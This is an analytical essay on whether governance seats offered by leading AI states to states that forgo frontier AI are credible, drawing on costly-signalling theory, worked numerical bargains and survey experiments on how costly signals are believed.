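# Costly Signalling and the Credibility of Governance Seats Offered by Leading AI States

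## What is offered to states that give up frontier AI, and why it is doubted

Frontier AI usually means the most capable general-purpose AI systems at a given time. Only a few states have companies that can afford a frontier training run, the long and very expensive computation that produces such a system. According to *Options and Motivations for International AI Benefit Sharing* (Dennis, Manning et al., 2025), a report for the Centre for the Governance of AI (GovAI), these states were mainly the United States and China at the start of 2025, and companies in France, Canada and the United Arab Emirates hoped to catch up.

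Researchers and company heads have begun to ask on what terms other states might agree not to develop frontier AI, and they usually propose a bargain. A leading state, meaning one whose companies or agencies build the most capable systems, offers money, access to its models, protection, or a seat in a body that advises on or decides AI matters. In exchange, the other state gives up frontier development or promises never to begin it. A seat in particular can be granted while giving up almost nothing, so a government that receives one may reasonably wonder how much it can infer about the leading state's intentions.

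### The bargain

*A Blueprint for Multinational Advanced AI Development* (2025) estimates that the United States controls about 75% of the world's AI computing power. Brookings' *Middle power AI agency* puts private investment in AI in 2025 at nearly $286 billion in the United States and $12.4 billion in China, though the Chinese figure leaves out much of the state's own funding. The gap between the two countries' models is smaller. By the end of June 2026, Chinese developers were releasing open-weight models, which anyone can download and run, that rivalled Claude Opus 4.8 from the American company Anthropic, according to Axios' *Trump administration lifts restrictions on Anthropic's Fable 5* (2026).

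Giving up frontier AI would be a much larger sacrifice for China, which would lose a working programme, than for Japan or the larger European states, which would lose only the option of building one. In a June 2026 interview with Tom Reed, Anton Leicht, a fellow at the Carnegie Endowment for International Peace, estimated that a frontier model built jointly by a group of allied democracies would cost about $500 billion over four years, plus roughly $100 billion for every six months of delay. The project would need about three million of Nvidia's Blackwell-class chips and, at first, American coding agents, and Washington could block access to both. Leicht thinks the allies could afford the project but probably won't attempt it, so promising not to build a model would be a modest concession. It would still be worth something, since he also regards a home-built model as the only sure hedge against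 American systems getting far ahead.

One reason for a leading state to offer benefits in return for restraint is that races make everybody careless. Dennis and colleagues identify three kinds of motive for sharing AI's benefits: economic growth in poorer countries, those countries' technological self-determination, and the geopolitical interests of the states at the frontier. Trading benefits for restraint falls under the third. Being first brings large advantages, so competitors accept more risk than is good for them collectively. If a lagging state trusts that it will get a share anyway, it has less to lose by falling behind, and it may do better by cutting its own AI spending than by gambling on a winner-take-all race. Justen (2024) adds in *Sharing the AI Windfall* that a secure lead would give American developers room to slow down and do more safety work. In a July 2026 statement, covered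 in The Decoder's *Frontier AI developers urge international coordination to pace automated research*, staff and executives of the leading companies wrote that no company or country can easily slow down alone.

The other reason is power. Dario Amodei, Anthropic's chief executive, argued in a June 2026 essay that a nation with powerful AI facing one three years behind could resemble Second World War marines facing medieval swordsmen. Anyone who believes that has cause to want the lead for its own sake. A leading state will ask everyone else to stand down whether it wants time for safety work or wants to be unassailable, so other governments cannot tell its motive from the request alone.

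Justen lists four kinds of benefits the United States could offer in return for giving up frontier AI: money and resources, access to frontier models, help with national security, and "seats at the table". Access could be limited in several ways. The United States could share a narrow medical model instead of a general one, or a model one to three generations behind its best, and it could monitor the recipient's use or slow it down.

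Existing proposals draw on this list unevenly, and several leave out a governance seat. Amodei wants a coalition of democracies whose members share chips, economic benefits and defence, and deny chips to adversaries. Each member would keep full authority over its own affairs, which for the United States would presumably include its own training runs. Chatham House, the London policy institute, describes a path on which a middle power commits to one superpower's AI ecosystem in return for guaranteed access, security and lower costs. Belfield (2025), in *Domestic frontier AI regulation, an IAEA for AI, an NPT for AI*, proposes a Secure Chips Agreement modelled on the Nuclear Non-Proliferation Treaty. States could import the best AI chips only after an international agency had found that they complied with its safeguards. This would require states to regulate frontier AI, which is less demanding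 than giving it up. Belfield still concedes that the agreement may attract the old complaint against the nuclear treaty, that it divides states into those that may hold a dangerous capability and those that may not.

A weakness of most of these benefits is that the giver can stop providing them. Justen separates benefits by how easily the recipient can tell it has received them and how easily the giver can take them back. Cash is easy to verify and hard to take back. Access to a model that stays on the developer's servers is easy to take back, because the developer can cut it off at any moment.

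On 12 June 2026 the US government ordered Anthropic to suspend all access by foreign nationals to its two newest models, Fable 5 and Mythos 5. The letter gave no specific details of the security concern, according to Anthropic's *Statement on the US government directive to suspend access to Fable 5* (2026). The company had no reliable way of sorting its users by nationality, as the law professor Rozenshtein pointed out in *A Kill Switch for Frontier AI* (2026), and within hours it had switched both models off for everyone. Rozenshtein called the order the first use of export controls to govern access to an AI model. Washington lifted the controls on Fable 5 after 18 days. It had broken no treaty by imposing them, and American customers had lost access too, so the episode is weak evidence that the United States would cheat on a sharing agreement. It is rather better evidence that Washington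 can easily cut off access abroad, since one letter was enough.

*AI Sovereignty, Diffusion, and Risk*, a memo from Stanford's Program on Geopolitics, Technology, and Governance, draws on a workshop held five days after the order. It reports that the main international reaction concerned an American "kill switch", and that other countries often do not see the United States as a credible long-term partner. The workshop's participants came from civil society, industry and academia, so the memo's account of governments' views is second-hand.

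### Sharing benefits and sharing power

Justen distinguishes benefit-sharing from power-sharing. Benefit-sharing passes on gains from AI without significantly altering the balance of power between giver and recipient, while power-sharing strengthens the recipient enough to change that balance. Justen's examples of power-sharing are handing over the weights of a frontier model (the numbers that make it up, which the recipient could use to run its own copy), offensive military technology, and veto authority over key decisions to develop or deploy frontier AI. Justen admits the line is fuzzy. A financial transfer is the standard example of benefit-sharing, but a very large and irrevocable one begins to look like power-sharing.

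Ordinary benefits might persuade a state to adopt safety rules, but Justen thinks the United States may have to share power to get a state to sacrifice something like its own advanced AI programme. China is the obvious example. If it stopped its programme, it would have to worry that the United States might defect, keep sole control of the technology and give it little in return. In a tense period, China might even prefer attacking American data centres to stopping.

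Justen lists seats among the benefits but notes that a seat with significant decision-making power is better classed as power-sharing. Classifying a particular seat therefore requires imagining a decision that the leading state wants and the seat-holder opposes, such as deploying a new model, whether inside its developer or outside. The seat is a share of power if its holder can stop the deployment or get it changed, and a benefit if the deployment would go ahead unchanged. The subject of the decision matters as much as how much influence the holder has over it, because a state may have complete control over the wording of a conference communiqué and none over anybody's training run.

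*The Politics of AI Benefit-Sharing* (Wiaterek and Snoeij, 2025) argues that past schemes for sharing benefits have rarely reduced imbalances of power. In global health, poorer countries have given access to their genetic resources but have usually not received the resulting products, such as those for pandemics, in return. The essay is short, argues for a cause, and relies on two or three examples. But Dennis and colleagues, who are more favourable to benefit-sharing, also warn that a recipient may end up more dependent than it was before the deal if a frontier state withdraws benefits the recipient had planned on.

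### The argument against the seat

The doubt about seats can now take a more exact form:

1. A seat that can block nothing costs the leading state little to give.
2. A leading state that means to ignore the seat-holders would therefore offer it as readily as one that means to listen.
3. So the offer tells a forgoing state nothing about which of the two it faces.
4. So a forgoing state should not give up anything large in exchange for the seat.

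Economists call this kind of offer cheap talk because the sender loses almost nothing by making it, whether or not the sender is sincere.

Premise 1 is plainly true of an invitation to a conference, but less certain for other seats with no blocking power. Justen's list of possible offers includes regular briefings on American AI development, which would oblige the United States to reveal things it might rather keep secret. That is a cost even if the states being briefed can't block anything. Premise 2 has a gap too. A state that intends to ignore its partners may find a formal body more of a nuisance than a sincere state would, because each objection that it overrides goes on the record. Whether that embarrassment would deter anyone is an empirical question, but it is hard to believe that it would if the stakes are anything like those Amodei describes.

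The step from 3 to 4 is the weakest in the argument. A seat may be worth having even if the offer reveals nothing about the giver, because it may bring information or a place to meet other states with the same grievance. Reaching 4 requires the further premise that a seat without blocking power is worth little apart from what it reveals about the giver's intentions. That is plausible for most such seats, but it has to be shown case by case.

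The argument also depends heavily on the sacrifice being large. A state that could never have paid its part of Leicht's $500 billion loses little by accepting a weak seat, so it might as well accept one. Justen suggests that bigger sacrifices could be made in small, reversible steps. China could at first halt its programme without dismantling it, so that it could restart if the United States broke the agreement. The argument is therefore strongest for a state that must permanently give up a real programme, such as China, the rival whose restraint Washington would presumably most want.

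Even a sincere offer can be doubted, because the giver's incentives may change. *Preparing for the Intelligence Explosion* (2025) describes a hypothetical agreement between the United States and China, made before either knows who will reach superintelligence first, that the winner will share. Suppose that a state attaches the value *u*(*x*) to controlling a share *x* of the world's power and resources, with *u*(0) = 0. It prefers a guaranteed 20% to a 20% chance of everything whenever *u*(0.2) > 0.2 × *u*(1). If *u* is the square root, for instance, the guarantee is worth about 0.45 and the gamble 0.20, so both states should sign. But once one of them has won, it must choose between keeping everything, worth 1, and honouring the deal, worth 0.45. Sharing is no longer in its interest, so the agreement has to bind it beforehand.

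The power shift problem is that a state that becomes much stronger can break its promises with few consequences. Justen observes that the problem does damage even if the shift never comes, since other states need only believe that it might in order to refuse deals they would otherwise want. The essay offers no solution. Timing therefore matters for seats, because a right to be heard depends entirely on the leading state's goodwill once it has a decisive advantage, while the power to stop a training run before it produces that advantage does not.

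### Degrees of voice

Voice, meaning influence on a decision, ranges from a seat at a meeting to control of the machinery. Justen's list covers most of this range, from conference invitations and regular updates to decision rights. Six levels are enough to classify most seats.

| Rung | What the holder has | Can the leading state go ahead regardless? |
|---|---|---|
| Invited | A place at a conference or in a working group | Yes |
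| Informed | Regular briefings on the leading state's AI work | Yes |
| Consulted | A chance to give its opinion before a decision, for example on how to test a new model | Yes, after listening |
| Voting | A vote that counts towards the result | Yes, if it can outvote the holder or if the result does not bind it |
| Able to block | A veto, or a share in a minority large enough to stop a decision | Only by breaking the rules |
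| Holding a physical key | Control over something that training or deployment cannot run without | Only by getting round the lock |

This ranking is rough. One vote among fifty in a body whose resolutions bind nobody may be worth less to a state than being consulted privately by an ally that needs its airfields. The highest-ranked offer is the least familiar and has so far only been proposed. *International Security Applications of Flexible Hardware-Enabled Guarantees* (2025) describes AI chips with built-in controls that would let each bloc of states disable much of the others' AI computing power through an operating licence. A narrower version would cover only training runs that push the frontier, or large new deployments. States are expected to use this veto rarely. Its purpose would be to give lagging states bargaining power when they want the leaders to slow down or share technology.

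Three questions help to judge any particular seat, whether it concerns AI or some older technology.

The first question is what a state could block by holding the seat. The state can judge this from the body's rules and decisions, and the best evidence is a decision that the leading state wanted and did not get.

The second is what the giver loses by granting the seat. This includes money, secrecy and freedom of action, as well as losses the giver would suffer only if it later broke its word.

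The third kind of evidence is how the recipients responded. Their actions are more reliable than their official statements, because a government may praise its new seat while quietly keeping its own programme in reserve. Even real restraint is ambiguous evidence, because a state that gave up a weapon or a technology usually received protection or money along with the seat, and may have agreed for the sake of those.

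## How a costly offer differs from a cheap one

Economists worked out half a century ago, in the case of hiring, when an offer reveals something about whoever makes it. An employer can't tell before hiring which applicants are productive, and every applicant has a reason to claim to be. *Job Market Signaling* (Spence, 1973) showed that a diploma can solve this problem even if studying makes no one more productive, provided that studying costs less productive applicants more.

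### What makes an offer informative

Suppose, as Spence does, that weak workers produce 1 and strong workers produce 2. A unit of education costs a weak worker 1 and a strong worker a half. The employer pays 2 to anyone with at least *y* units of education and 1 to everybody else. A weak worker who buys *y* units ends up with 2 − *y*, which is less than the 1 available without education if *y* is more than 1. A strong worker ends up with 2 − *y*/2, which is more than 1 if *y* is less than 2. So when *y* is between 1 and 2, only strong workers study, and the employer is right to believe that educated workers are strong. If the employer asks for only half a unit, everyone studies, and the employer can't use education to tell strong workers from weak ones.

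A diploma distinguishes two kinds of applicant only if it costs one kind more than the other. If it cost everyone the same, it would attract both kinds or neither, however expensive it was. Spence adds that a characteristic can be a good signal for some jobs and useless for others, because its cost may vary with one ability and not with another. Similarly, a leading state that spends heavily on a deal shows that it badly wants the deal, but the other side may learn nothing about whether the state will keep it.

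Fearon (1997), in *Signaling Foreign Policy Interests*, applied the idea to states and distinguished two kinds of costly signal. A government sinks costs when it does something expensive at once, such as mobilising troops. It ties its hands when it arranges to suffer later if it goes back on its word, typically by making a public commitment that its voters would punish it for breaking. According to Martin (2010), in *International Institutions*, this distinction helped to separate signalling from commitment, which scholars of international relations had often confused. A sunk cost leaves the sender's later choices unchanged, so it can only reveal what the sender already wanted, whereas tied hands change what the sender will want to do later.

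A signal can be convincing even if it costs an honest sender nothing. Yoder (2026), in *Reassurance versus coercive bargaining*, defines the necessary cost as one that would fall on a hypothetical dishonest sender. A government that ties its hands and then keeps its promise never incurs the penalty for breaking it. Asking what a seat cost the giver is therefore slightly misleading, because a sincere giver may lose almost nothing by granting a seat that would ruin a dishonest one.

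Much of this theory was developed to explain threats, but a leading state that asks others to stand down needs to reassure them. Kydd (2000), in *Trust, Reassurance, and Cooperation*, concluded that trustworthy states can reassure one another through costly signals if they are willing to take greater risks for cooperation than untrustworthy states are. He applied his model to Mikhail Gorbachev's attempts to reassure the West at the end of the Cold War, and Yoder and Haynes (2020) tested it in the laboratory.

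Yoder thinks reassurance is systematically harder than threatening, partly because the signals available tend to hurt honest states too. If the United States gave a group of allies a veto over its frontier training runs, it might fall behind China even if it meant the allies no harm. A well-meaning leading state may therefore offer only a weak seat. Forgoing states would be wrong to read such a seat as proof of bad faith, because well-meaning and ill-meaning leaders both have reasons to offer one. Yoder also points out that a cooperative gesture may concern an issue the receiver cares little about. A real vote on standards for medical AI, for example, reveals little about how the leading state would treat an objection to its next frontier model.

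### Four ways of paying

Quek (2020), in *Four Costly Signaling Mechanisms*, noticed that Fearon's two types of signal differ in both when the sender incurs the cost and whether it can avoid it. A sender that sinks costs incurs them immediately and can't avoid them, while a sender that ties its hands incurs costs later, and only if it breaks its word. The other two combinations of timing and avoidability give two more types. The table applies all four to governance seats.

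| Kind of cost | When the sender pays | Does the sender's later conduct change the price? | What it might look like for a seat |
|---|---|---|---|
| Sunk | At once | No | Building a headquarters for a new agency |
| Instalment | Over the following years | No | Paying the agency's running costs |
| Tying hands | Later | Yes, it pays only if it breaks its word | A treaty promise backed by sanctions |
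| Reducible | At once | Yes, it gets some or all of it back by keeping its word | A deposit with a third party, returned after a set period of good conduct |

Real signals usually combine several kinds of cost. In Quek's main example, the United States builds a nuclear base in a foreign country to show that it will defend that country. Construction is a sunk cost, and guarding and maintaining the base are instalment costs. Building bomb shelters is a reducible cost, because the shelters will lower a government's losses if it goes to war. Quek also counts President Kennedy's evacuation of military families from Guantánamo during the Cuban missile crisis as a reducible cost.

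The shelters and the evacuation make a threat more believable by reducing what the sender would lose in a war. To make a promise of restraint more believable, the sender should instead get its money back if it doesn't exploit its strength. *Demonstrating Restraint* (Patell and Guest, 2026) adapts this idea to AI, proposing that the United States could place assets with an independent third party and forfeit them if it broke its commitment.

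Quek notes that some instalments are unavoidable, for instance when dismantling something would cost more than maintaining it, while others depend on the sender's continued willingness to pay. In the second case, the sender may also need to tie its hands before others will count on the money. This uncertainty is a drawback for a forgoing state, but if the leading state stops paying its share of an agency's budget, the forgoing state gets a warning. That warning has some value as long as the forgoing state can still restart its own programme.

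CSET, a research centre at Georgetown University, has applied Quek's scheme to AI policy. It lists votes in multilateral bodies among the ways a government can tie its hands, along with unilateral policy statements and public promises to test models. This classification is generous, because a vote ties a government's hands only if somebody will punish it for acting against that vote, and a government can vote for a resolution on responsible AI expecting that nobody will.

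### A bargain in numbers

Suppose a forgoing state would give up a programme worth 10 to it. It receives benefits worth 16 if the leading state keeps its word, and nothing if the leading state cheats. If the forgoing state's confidence that the leader will keep its word is *p*, the bargain has an expected value of 16 × *p*, so the state should accept only if *p* is at least 10/16, or 62.5%. Its confidence starts at 40%, which makes the bargain worth 6.4, so it refuses.

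The leading state is either sincere or exploiting, and only it knows which. A sincere leader gains 20 from the other state's abstention. An exploiting leader gains 30, because it gets the same freedom from competition and can later use its lead against the other state. These numbers are invented, and other numbers in the same order would lead to the same conclusions.

The leader now adds a seat on an advisory council, which costs either kind of leader 1 in staff time and briefings. If the seat were enough to win over the forgoing state, a sincere leader would gain a net 19 and an exploiter a net 29, so both would offer it. The offer therefore doesn't help the forgoing state tell them apart, and its confidence that the leader is sincere stays at 40%.

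Making the gesture more expensive does not make it better evidence of sincerity. Suppose the leader pays for a headquarters that is of no direct use to the forgoing state. A sincere leader would spend up to 20 to secure the abstention, and an exploiter up to 30. Both would pay anything below 20, but only the exploiter would pay between 20 and 30, so a sufficiently lavish gesture ought to alarm its recipient.

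That result depends on the exploiter valuing the abstention more than the sincere leader does, which is the reverse of the condition Kydd found for reassurance. If the two values were swapped, only the sincere leader would make a sunk payment between 20 and 30. The exploiter probably has more to gain in most cases, because the abstention gives it dominance as well as any time it wants for safety work. But a government terrified of an accident might pay almost any price for that time, while one that expects to win the race anyway might pay little for a rival's absence.

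A veto over frontier training runs is different because an exploiter loses more by granting it than a sincere leader does. The sincere leader loses 5, since the forgoing state will sometimes hold up a harmless run. The exploiter loses 35, because the runs it most wants are the ones the forgoing state would stop. The sincere leader still gains 15 overall, so it offers the veto, while the exploiter would lose 5 overall and does not. A forgoing state that receives the veto can therefore raise its confidence that the leader is sincere from 40% to 100%, and sign.

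For this to work, the exploiter must lose more from the veto than the 30 it gains from the abstention. If the veto could cancel only that gain, the exploiter would lose at most 30 and be no worse off than without the bargain. So the veto must also cover training runs or deployments that the leader would have carried out without the bargain. A say over jointly funded projects would not be enough if the leader kept its main programme outside them.

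The veto also has to be binding. If an exploiter can ignore it a fraction *q* of the time, the expected cost to the exploiter falls to 35 × (1 − *q*). The exploiter will offer the veto too once that cost is below 30, which happens when *q* is greater than 1/7. If it can ignore the veto one time in five, for example, the cost is 28 and the exploiter has a net gain of 2. Both kinds of leader then offer the veto, and the forgoing state can't tell them apart.

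The forgoing state may still do well to accept. It still thinks there is a 40% chance that its partner is sincere, and if an exploiter can ignore the veto one time in three, the veto restrains it the other two. If a restrained exploiter is as good as a sincere partner, the chance of receiving the 16 is 0.4 + 0.6 × 2/3, or 80%, which is above the 62.5% the forgoing state needs. On these numbers, accepting remains worthwhile unless an exploiter can ignore the veto more than five times in eight.

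A veto can persuade by showing what kind of state the leader is or by limiting what the leader can do, and these can conflict. *Trust, Cooperation and the Tradeoffs of Reciprocity* describes a version of this conflict in ordinary diplomacy. Strong rewards and punishments induce even hostile states to cooperate, so their cooperation reveals less about their intentions. A state that has to give up its programme for good should care more about the limits on the leader, because they let it sign with a leader it does not trust.

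### When the leader outgrows its promises

In the worked bargain, the leader's strength and aims never change. Patell and Guest consider what happens if both do. They ask how the United States could convince its rivals that it would not use AI to threaten their survival, even after gaining a decisive strategic advantage, meaning the ability to get its way indefinitely by every kind of power. They doubt that such an advantage will necessarily be possible, but rivals who merely feared it might still start a preventive war, which gives the United States a reason to reassure them.

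The power shift problem makes present costs a poor guide to future behaviour. A penalty that looks enormous today may be trivial to a country that AI has made many times richer. In the worked bargain, the shift would let an exploiter ignore the veto more of the time. An exploiter that foresaw this would accept the veto, obey it for years and ignore it once nobody could object. The veto therefore has to hold when the leader is strongest, which may be long after the agreement is signed.

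Patell and Guest call the other difficulty the type shift problem. Standard models treat a state as permanently sincere or aggressive, but governments change, and the same officials may become more ambitious when domination comes within reach. Let *p* be the chance that a restrained leader turns aggressive, *c* the rival's loss from a preventive war and *V* the larger loss it would suffer if the leader exploited its advantage. The rival holds back only if *p* × *V* is no greater than *c*. If exploitation would be ten times as bad as war, war looks better to the rival once the chance that the leader will turn aggressive exceeds one in ten, even if the leader is sincere today.

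This argument applies most strongly to signals that only reveal the leader's present aims, because they lose their value if those aims change. A penalty large enough to restrain an aggressive leader would also restrain one that turned aggressive later, unless that leader came to value domination more than the penalty allowed for. Patell and Guest treat the type shift as a threat to their tied-hands solution too, but on their own assumptions it threatens that solution only when the penalty is too small.

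They also prove that sunk costs can't work in their model. A restrained leader will pay up to the cost of the war, *c*, to avoid it. An aggressive leader will pay up to *c* plus whatever it expects to gain from domination afterwards. Any payment large enough to deter the aggressive leader would therefore be more than the restrained one would pay. Instalments fail for the same reason if the leader has to pay them whatever it does. The same logic would apply if a refusal to give up frontier AI replaced the war, because an exploiter has more to gain than a restrained leader from avoiding either.

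Tying hands works better, within limits. If the penalty for exploitation is at least as large as the gain from it, neither kind of leader will exploit its advantage. Both kinds will gladly make the promise, so the rival doesn't learn which kind it faces, but it no longer needs to know. The exploiter reveals itself only in the unusual case where it would rather fight at once than leave its advantage unused.

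A penalty of that size is hard to find. Patell and Guest doubt that American voters would punish a president for breaking a promise to an adversary, particularly if the breach seemed to benefit the United States. Yoder reports that in experiments the public punished broken assurances less than unfulfilled threats, or not at all. Allies might punish the leader instead, but Yoder notes that they must matter to the leader and be able to turn elsewhere. States that forgo frontier AI give up much of their ability to walk away, and so much of their power to impose the punishment that would have made the leader's promise believable.

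A deposit avoids some of this because the leader hands over the money beforehand, so nobody has to collect a fine from a superpower. In the worked bargain, the leader would have to deposit more than 30 and forfeit it if it cheated. Patell and Guest see three difficulties. If the deposit is returned on a fixed date, an aggressive leader can wait until then. A sum small enough for Congress to approve may be too small to matter to a country transformed by AI. An aggressive leader might also take the deposit back by force, though this would be harder if a third party destroyed the assets at the first sign of cheating. They think AI chips housed abroad might work as a deposit, since the United States could keep using them remotely in the meantime.

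Their strongest remedy is what they call a foreclosure guarantee, which removes an option altogether. The idea dates back to the 1950s, when the economist Thomas Schelling argued that states could make their commitments more credible by tying their own hands (Reiter 2025, *Tied Hands and the Search for Credibility*). For AI, the leader might build only systems that lack the most threatening capabilities or that refuse to use them even when the operator asks. A rival that was certain of the guarantee would no longer need to fear that the leader might change its mind.

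Certainty is hard to achieve. Developers can't yet make AI systems refuse reliably. The rival would have to check every system it knew about and be satisfied that there were no secret ones. A system without dangerous capabilities could still help to invent a weapon or train a successor without the safeguard. In *Finding Ways to Credibly Signal the Benignness of AI Development and Deployment*, Brundage also raises a political obstacle: a state might have to give up more flexibility than it is willing to lose.

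Patell and Guest conclude that credible restraint would be very hard if rivals were sure that the United States was about to become dominant and wanted to abuse its position. They are more hopeful if rivals are unsure of either point, because each modest measure then only has to bring the fear below the level at which war looks worthwhile. Similarly, a forgoing state that needs 62.5% confidence can tolerate a fair amount of doubt, and it may need the promise to last only until the balance of power changes again.

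### Handing over the decision

Political economists have studied a way to remove an option without new technology. The party making a promise hands the decision to the party that doubts the promise.

*Why Did the West Extend the Franchise?* (Acemoglu and Robinson, 2000) seeks to explain why elites in nineteenth-century Europe gave poorer people the vote. A frightened elite could have bought off unrest by spending more on the poor, and sometimes did. But the threat of revolution came and went, as Acemoglu and Robinson stress in *Theory of Political Transitions*, so generosity during a crisis did not guarantee generosity after it. Once the poor had the vote, they could help decide future taxes and spending. Acemoglu and Robinson (2006) write that political institutions help in "regulating the future allocation of political power".

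A forgoing state is in a similar position to the poor in this story. Its ability to build frontier AI, or at least to threaten to, gives the leading state a reason to negotiate. It loses bargaining power when it dismantles its programme, and probably also if it merely falls further behind. Payments and model access granted while the threat is strong may stop once it weakens. A share in future decisions about training and deployment would not depend on the threat in the same way, provided the forgoing state obtained that share before disarming.

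The comparison has limits. Acemoglu and Robinson mention Latin American coups that aimed specifically at reducing redistribution, so an elite can take back decision rights if it still commands the army, as a leading state always does. Acemoglu and Robinson (2018) also corrected the formal model in the franchise paper, changing its first proposition, and *Democratization as a Continuous Choice* (2020) comments on that correction. The intuition about temporary threats seems more reliable than the mathematics.

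The other standard example is England after the Glorious Revolution of 1688. In a 1989 article, Douglass North and Barry Weingast argued that the Stuart kings had been bad credit risks because nobody could force them to repay. After 1688 Parliament controlled taxation and could hold the Crown to its loans, which, they argued, is why the Crown could borrow more. Within nine years the government's debt rose from about £1 million to nearly £17 million, and by the end of the 1690s it was borrowing at 6 to 8% instead of the 14% it had paid a few years earlier.

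Historians have since questioned the evidence. Gregory Clark found no break around 1688 in the returns on English land and rent charges over several centuries. Nathan Sussman and Yishay Yafeh found that British borrowing costs stayed high and volatile for decades afterwards and moved mainly with wars and political instability. David Stasavage argued that lenders' confidence depended on which party held power and was greater under the Whigs, who had closer ties to the government's creditors. Stasavage's objection is the most relevant to AI, because a veto protects a forgoing state only if whoever holds it shares that state's interests when the decision comes. A blocking minority made up of the leading state's closest allies may not protect other states.

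### Cheap to make and cheap to keep

A cheap offer is usually easy to keep. If a leading state offers quarterly briefings on its AI work, or a place on an expert panel, it has almost no reason to withdraw them later, so the forgoing state can be nearly certain of receiving them. The forgoing state may fully believe the offer and still rate the seat low, because briefings are worth little to it.

The best objection to the thesis that recipients discount a seat because it cost the giver little is that the thesis combines two separate judgments. Recipients judge how likely they are to get the seat and its powers, and how much those powers are worth to them. They can be 98% confident of getting a weak seat that is worth almost nothing, while a veto over a superpower's training runs might be worth a great deal but be very unlikely to materialize. If the problem is low value, making the seat costlier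 for the giver won't fix it, because spending more on a council's building, for example, doesn't give the council more power.

The objection also shows how a bargain might succeed without any signal. In the worked example, the forgoing state gives up 10 and expects 6.4 in return, a shortfall of 3.6. Suppose the leading state adds something that the forgoing state is sure to receive and values at 3.6. The forgoing state then breaks even at 40% confidence, although it has learned nothing about its partner. A cash payment would work, since either kind of leader would be willing to pay 3.6. So would an advisory seat, if the forgoing state valued the information or prestige that highly. If it valued the seat at only 1, the confidence it needs would fall from 62.5% to 56.25%, still above the 40% it starts with.

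Cost to the giver and value to the recipient are therefore separate quantities, and a seat's cheapness is not by itself a reason to doubt the offer. It becomes one when the leading state presents the seat as evidence that it will keep a larger promise, such as sharing the benefits of superintelligence in ten years' time. The briefings that come with the seat are nearly certain, but they are not evidence of this, because an exploiter would provide them too. A forgoing state that sells its programme for a sure 3.6 and a 40% chance of 16 also has a 60% chance of losing 6.4. If the worst case is domination by another country, few governments would judge the deal by its average outcome.

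Even cheap talk can carry information when the parties want similar things. The standard result comes from Vincent Crawford and Joel Sobel, and *Multi Dimensional Diplomacy* (Trager, 2024) summarises it as a link between aligned interests and precise communication. Suppose a leading state tells its partners, on a scale from 0 to 1, how dangerous a new model would be in the hands of hackers. Before the briefing, the partners consider every level equally likely. They want to strengthen their power grids and hospitals exactly as much as the danger requires. The leading state wants them to do 0.1 more than that, because it doesn't pay for the work.

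The partners can't take a precise figure at face value, since the leader would always exaggerate it slightly. A cruder message can still be honest. Suppose the leader says "low" when the danger is below 0.3 and "high" otherwise, and the partners respond with the average for each range, 0.15 or 0.65. At a danger of exactly 0.3, the leader would like them to prepare at 0.4, which is equally far from both responses. Below that point it prefers the low response and above it the high one, so it has no reason to lie. If the leader wanted them to overshoot by 0.25 or more, no message would be credible and the briefings would be useless.

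An advisory seat may thus be a reliable source of news about shared dangers, such as stolen models or a flaw in widely used software. It doesn't help the forgoing state tell whether the leader is an exploiter, because sincere leaders and exploiters both want to be thought sincere. Trager also reports a result by Marco Battaglini that suggests one improvement. When a question has several dimensions and the listener hears from more than one informed party, the parties' messages can in principle reveal everything they know. A forgoing state might therefore learn more from a council where Washington and Beijing both had to give briefings than from a private line to either.

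## Experiments on whether costly signals are believed

The argument against the seat assumes that a government will notice when an offer is not a costly signal and trust it less for that reason. Diplomatic history is a poor test of this assumption because, as Quek (2016) points out in *Are Costly Signals More Credible?*, other influences almost always confound the effect of a costly signal. Experiments can vary how costly a signal is while holding the rest of the situation fixed. However, their participants are people playing games or answering surveys, not governments, so applying the results to a bargain over AI requires some care.

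### How receivers respond to cost

In Quek's 2016 games, played for real rewards, a sender threatened a receiver, who could give way or stand firm. Chance determined how resolved the sender was. The sender could make the threat for free or attach a sunk cost of 2, on a scale that ran up to 10. Quek chose the payoffs so that, if everyone reasoned correctly, only resolved senders would take on the cost, and receivers could use it to tell serious threats from bluffs.

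Resolved senders paid more often than unresolved ones, as the theory predicts, but receivers were equally likely to give way whether or not the sender had paid. Quek ran the game online with workers recruited through Amazon's Mechanical Turk, and in a laboratory with participants from MIT. Of those who received a free threat, 51% gave way online and 56% in the laboratory.

An unsure receiver may give way out of caution, so these percentages don't show that half the receivers believed a free threat. The bigger problem for the theory is that receivers treated paid and free threats alike. If forgoing states read offers the way Quek's receivers read threats, a sincere leader would earn no more trust by granting a costly veto than by offering an advisory seat.

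A cost of 2 may have been too small to impress participants. Quek's later study tested a higher cost and all four kinds of cost. In December 2017, 1,707 American adults, again from Mechanical Turk, read that Country X had threatened war unless Country Z withdrew from a disputed territory. Each participant read about only one kind of cost, set at 0, 2 or 10, where 10 meant "extremely costly". They then rated how likely X was to carry out its threat, from 0 (very unlikely) to 6 (very likely). The table gives the average ratings.

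| Kind of cost | Cost of 0 | Cost of 2 | Cost of 10 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Sunk | 3.42 | 2.99 | 4.27 |
| Tying hands | 4.45 | 4.18 | 4.91 |
| Instalment | 4.00 | 3.85 | 4.35 |
| Reducible | 3.11 | 4.04 | 4.95 |

Raising the cost from 0 to 10 made the threat more believable for every kind of signal except instalments, where chance could explain the difference. A cost of 2 helped only when X could recover it by carrying out the threat. For sunk costs, tied hands and instalments, belief was slightly lower at 2 than at 0, though chance could explain each of these drops. Quek links this pattern to Fearon's conjecture that a half-hearted signal may reveal that the sender would not pay for a bigger one. An advisory council with a small budget might therefore earn a leading state no more trust than a speech would, which is roughly what follows from the argument against the seat.

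The rise in belief with reducible costs appears to support the idea of a deposit, but the table may exaggerate it. All four threats in the first column are equivalent, since X loses nothing whatever it does, yet belief in them ranges from 3.11 to 4.45. That spread is larger than the effect of raising a sunk, tied-hands or instalment cost from 0 to 10. With about 140 people in each group, chance is an unlikely explanation, so the wording probably mattered. Reducible costs start from the lowest figure in the column and finish level with tied hands, so part of their rise may reflect the low starting point.

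Quek also didn't tell participants what X stood to gain, so they couldn't work out whether a bluffer would have found a cost of 10 worth paying, which is the comparison the theory depends on. The results suggest that people treat expense in general as a sign of sincerity. This habit could mislead a forgoing state because, with the numbers in the worked bargain, an exploiter will pay more than a sincere leader for a grand but useless headquarters.

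Politicians also seem to respond to costly signals. *Tying Hands, Sinking Costs, and Leader Attributes* (Yarhi-Milo, Kertzer and Renshon, 2018) reports a survey experiment on members of the Knesset, Israel's parliament. Both sunk costs and tied hands made a state look more resolved to the legislators and to the public. But the legislators differed widely in how credible they found a given signal, depending on their foreign policy dispositions rather than their military or political experience. If a leading state offers the same seat to two governments, or to one government before and after an election, they may judge the offer's credibility quite differently.

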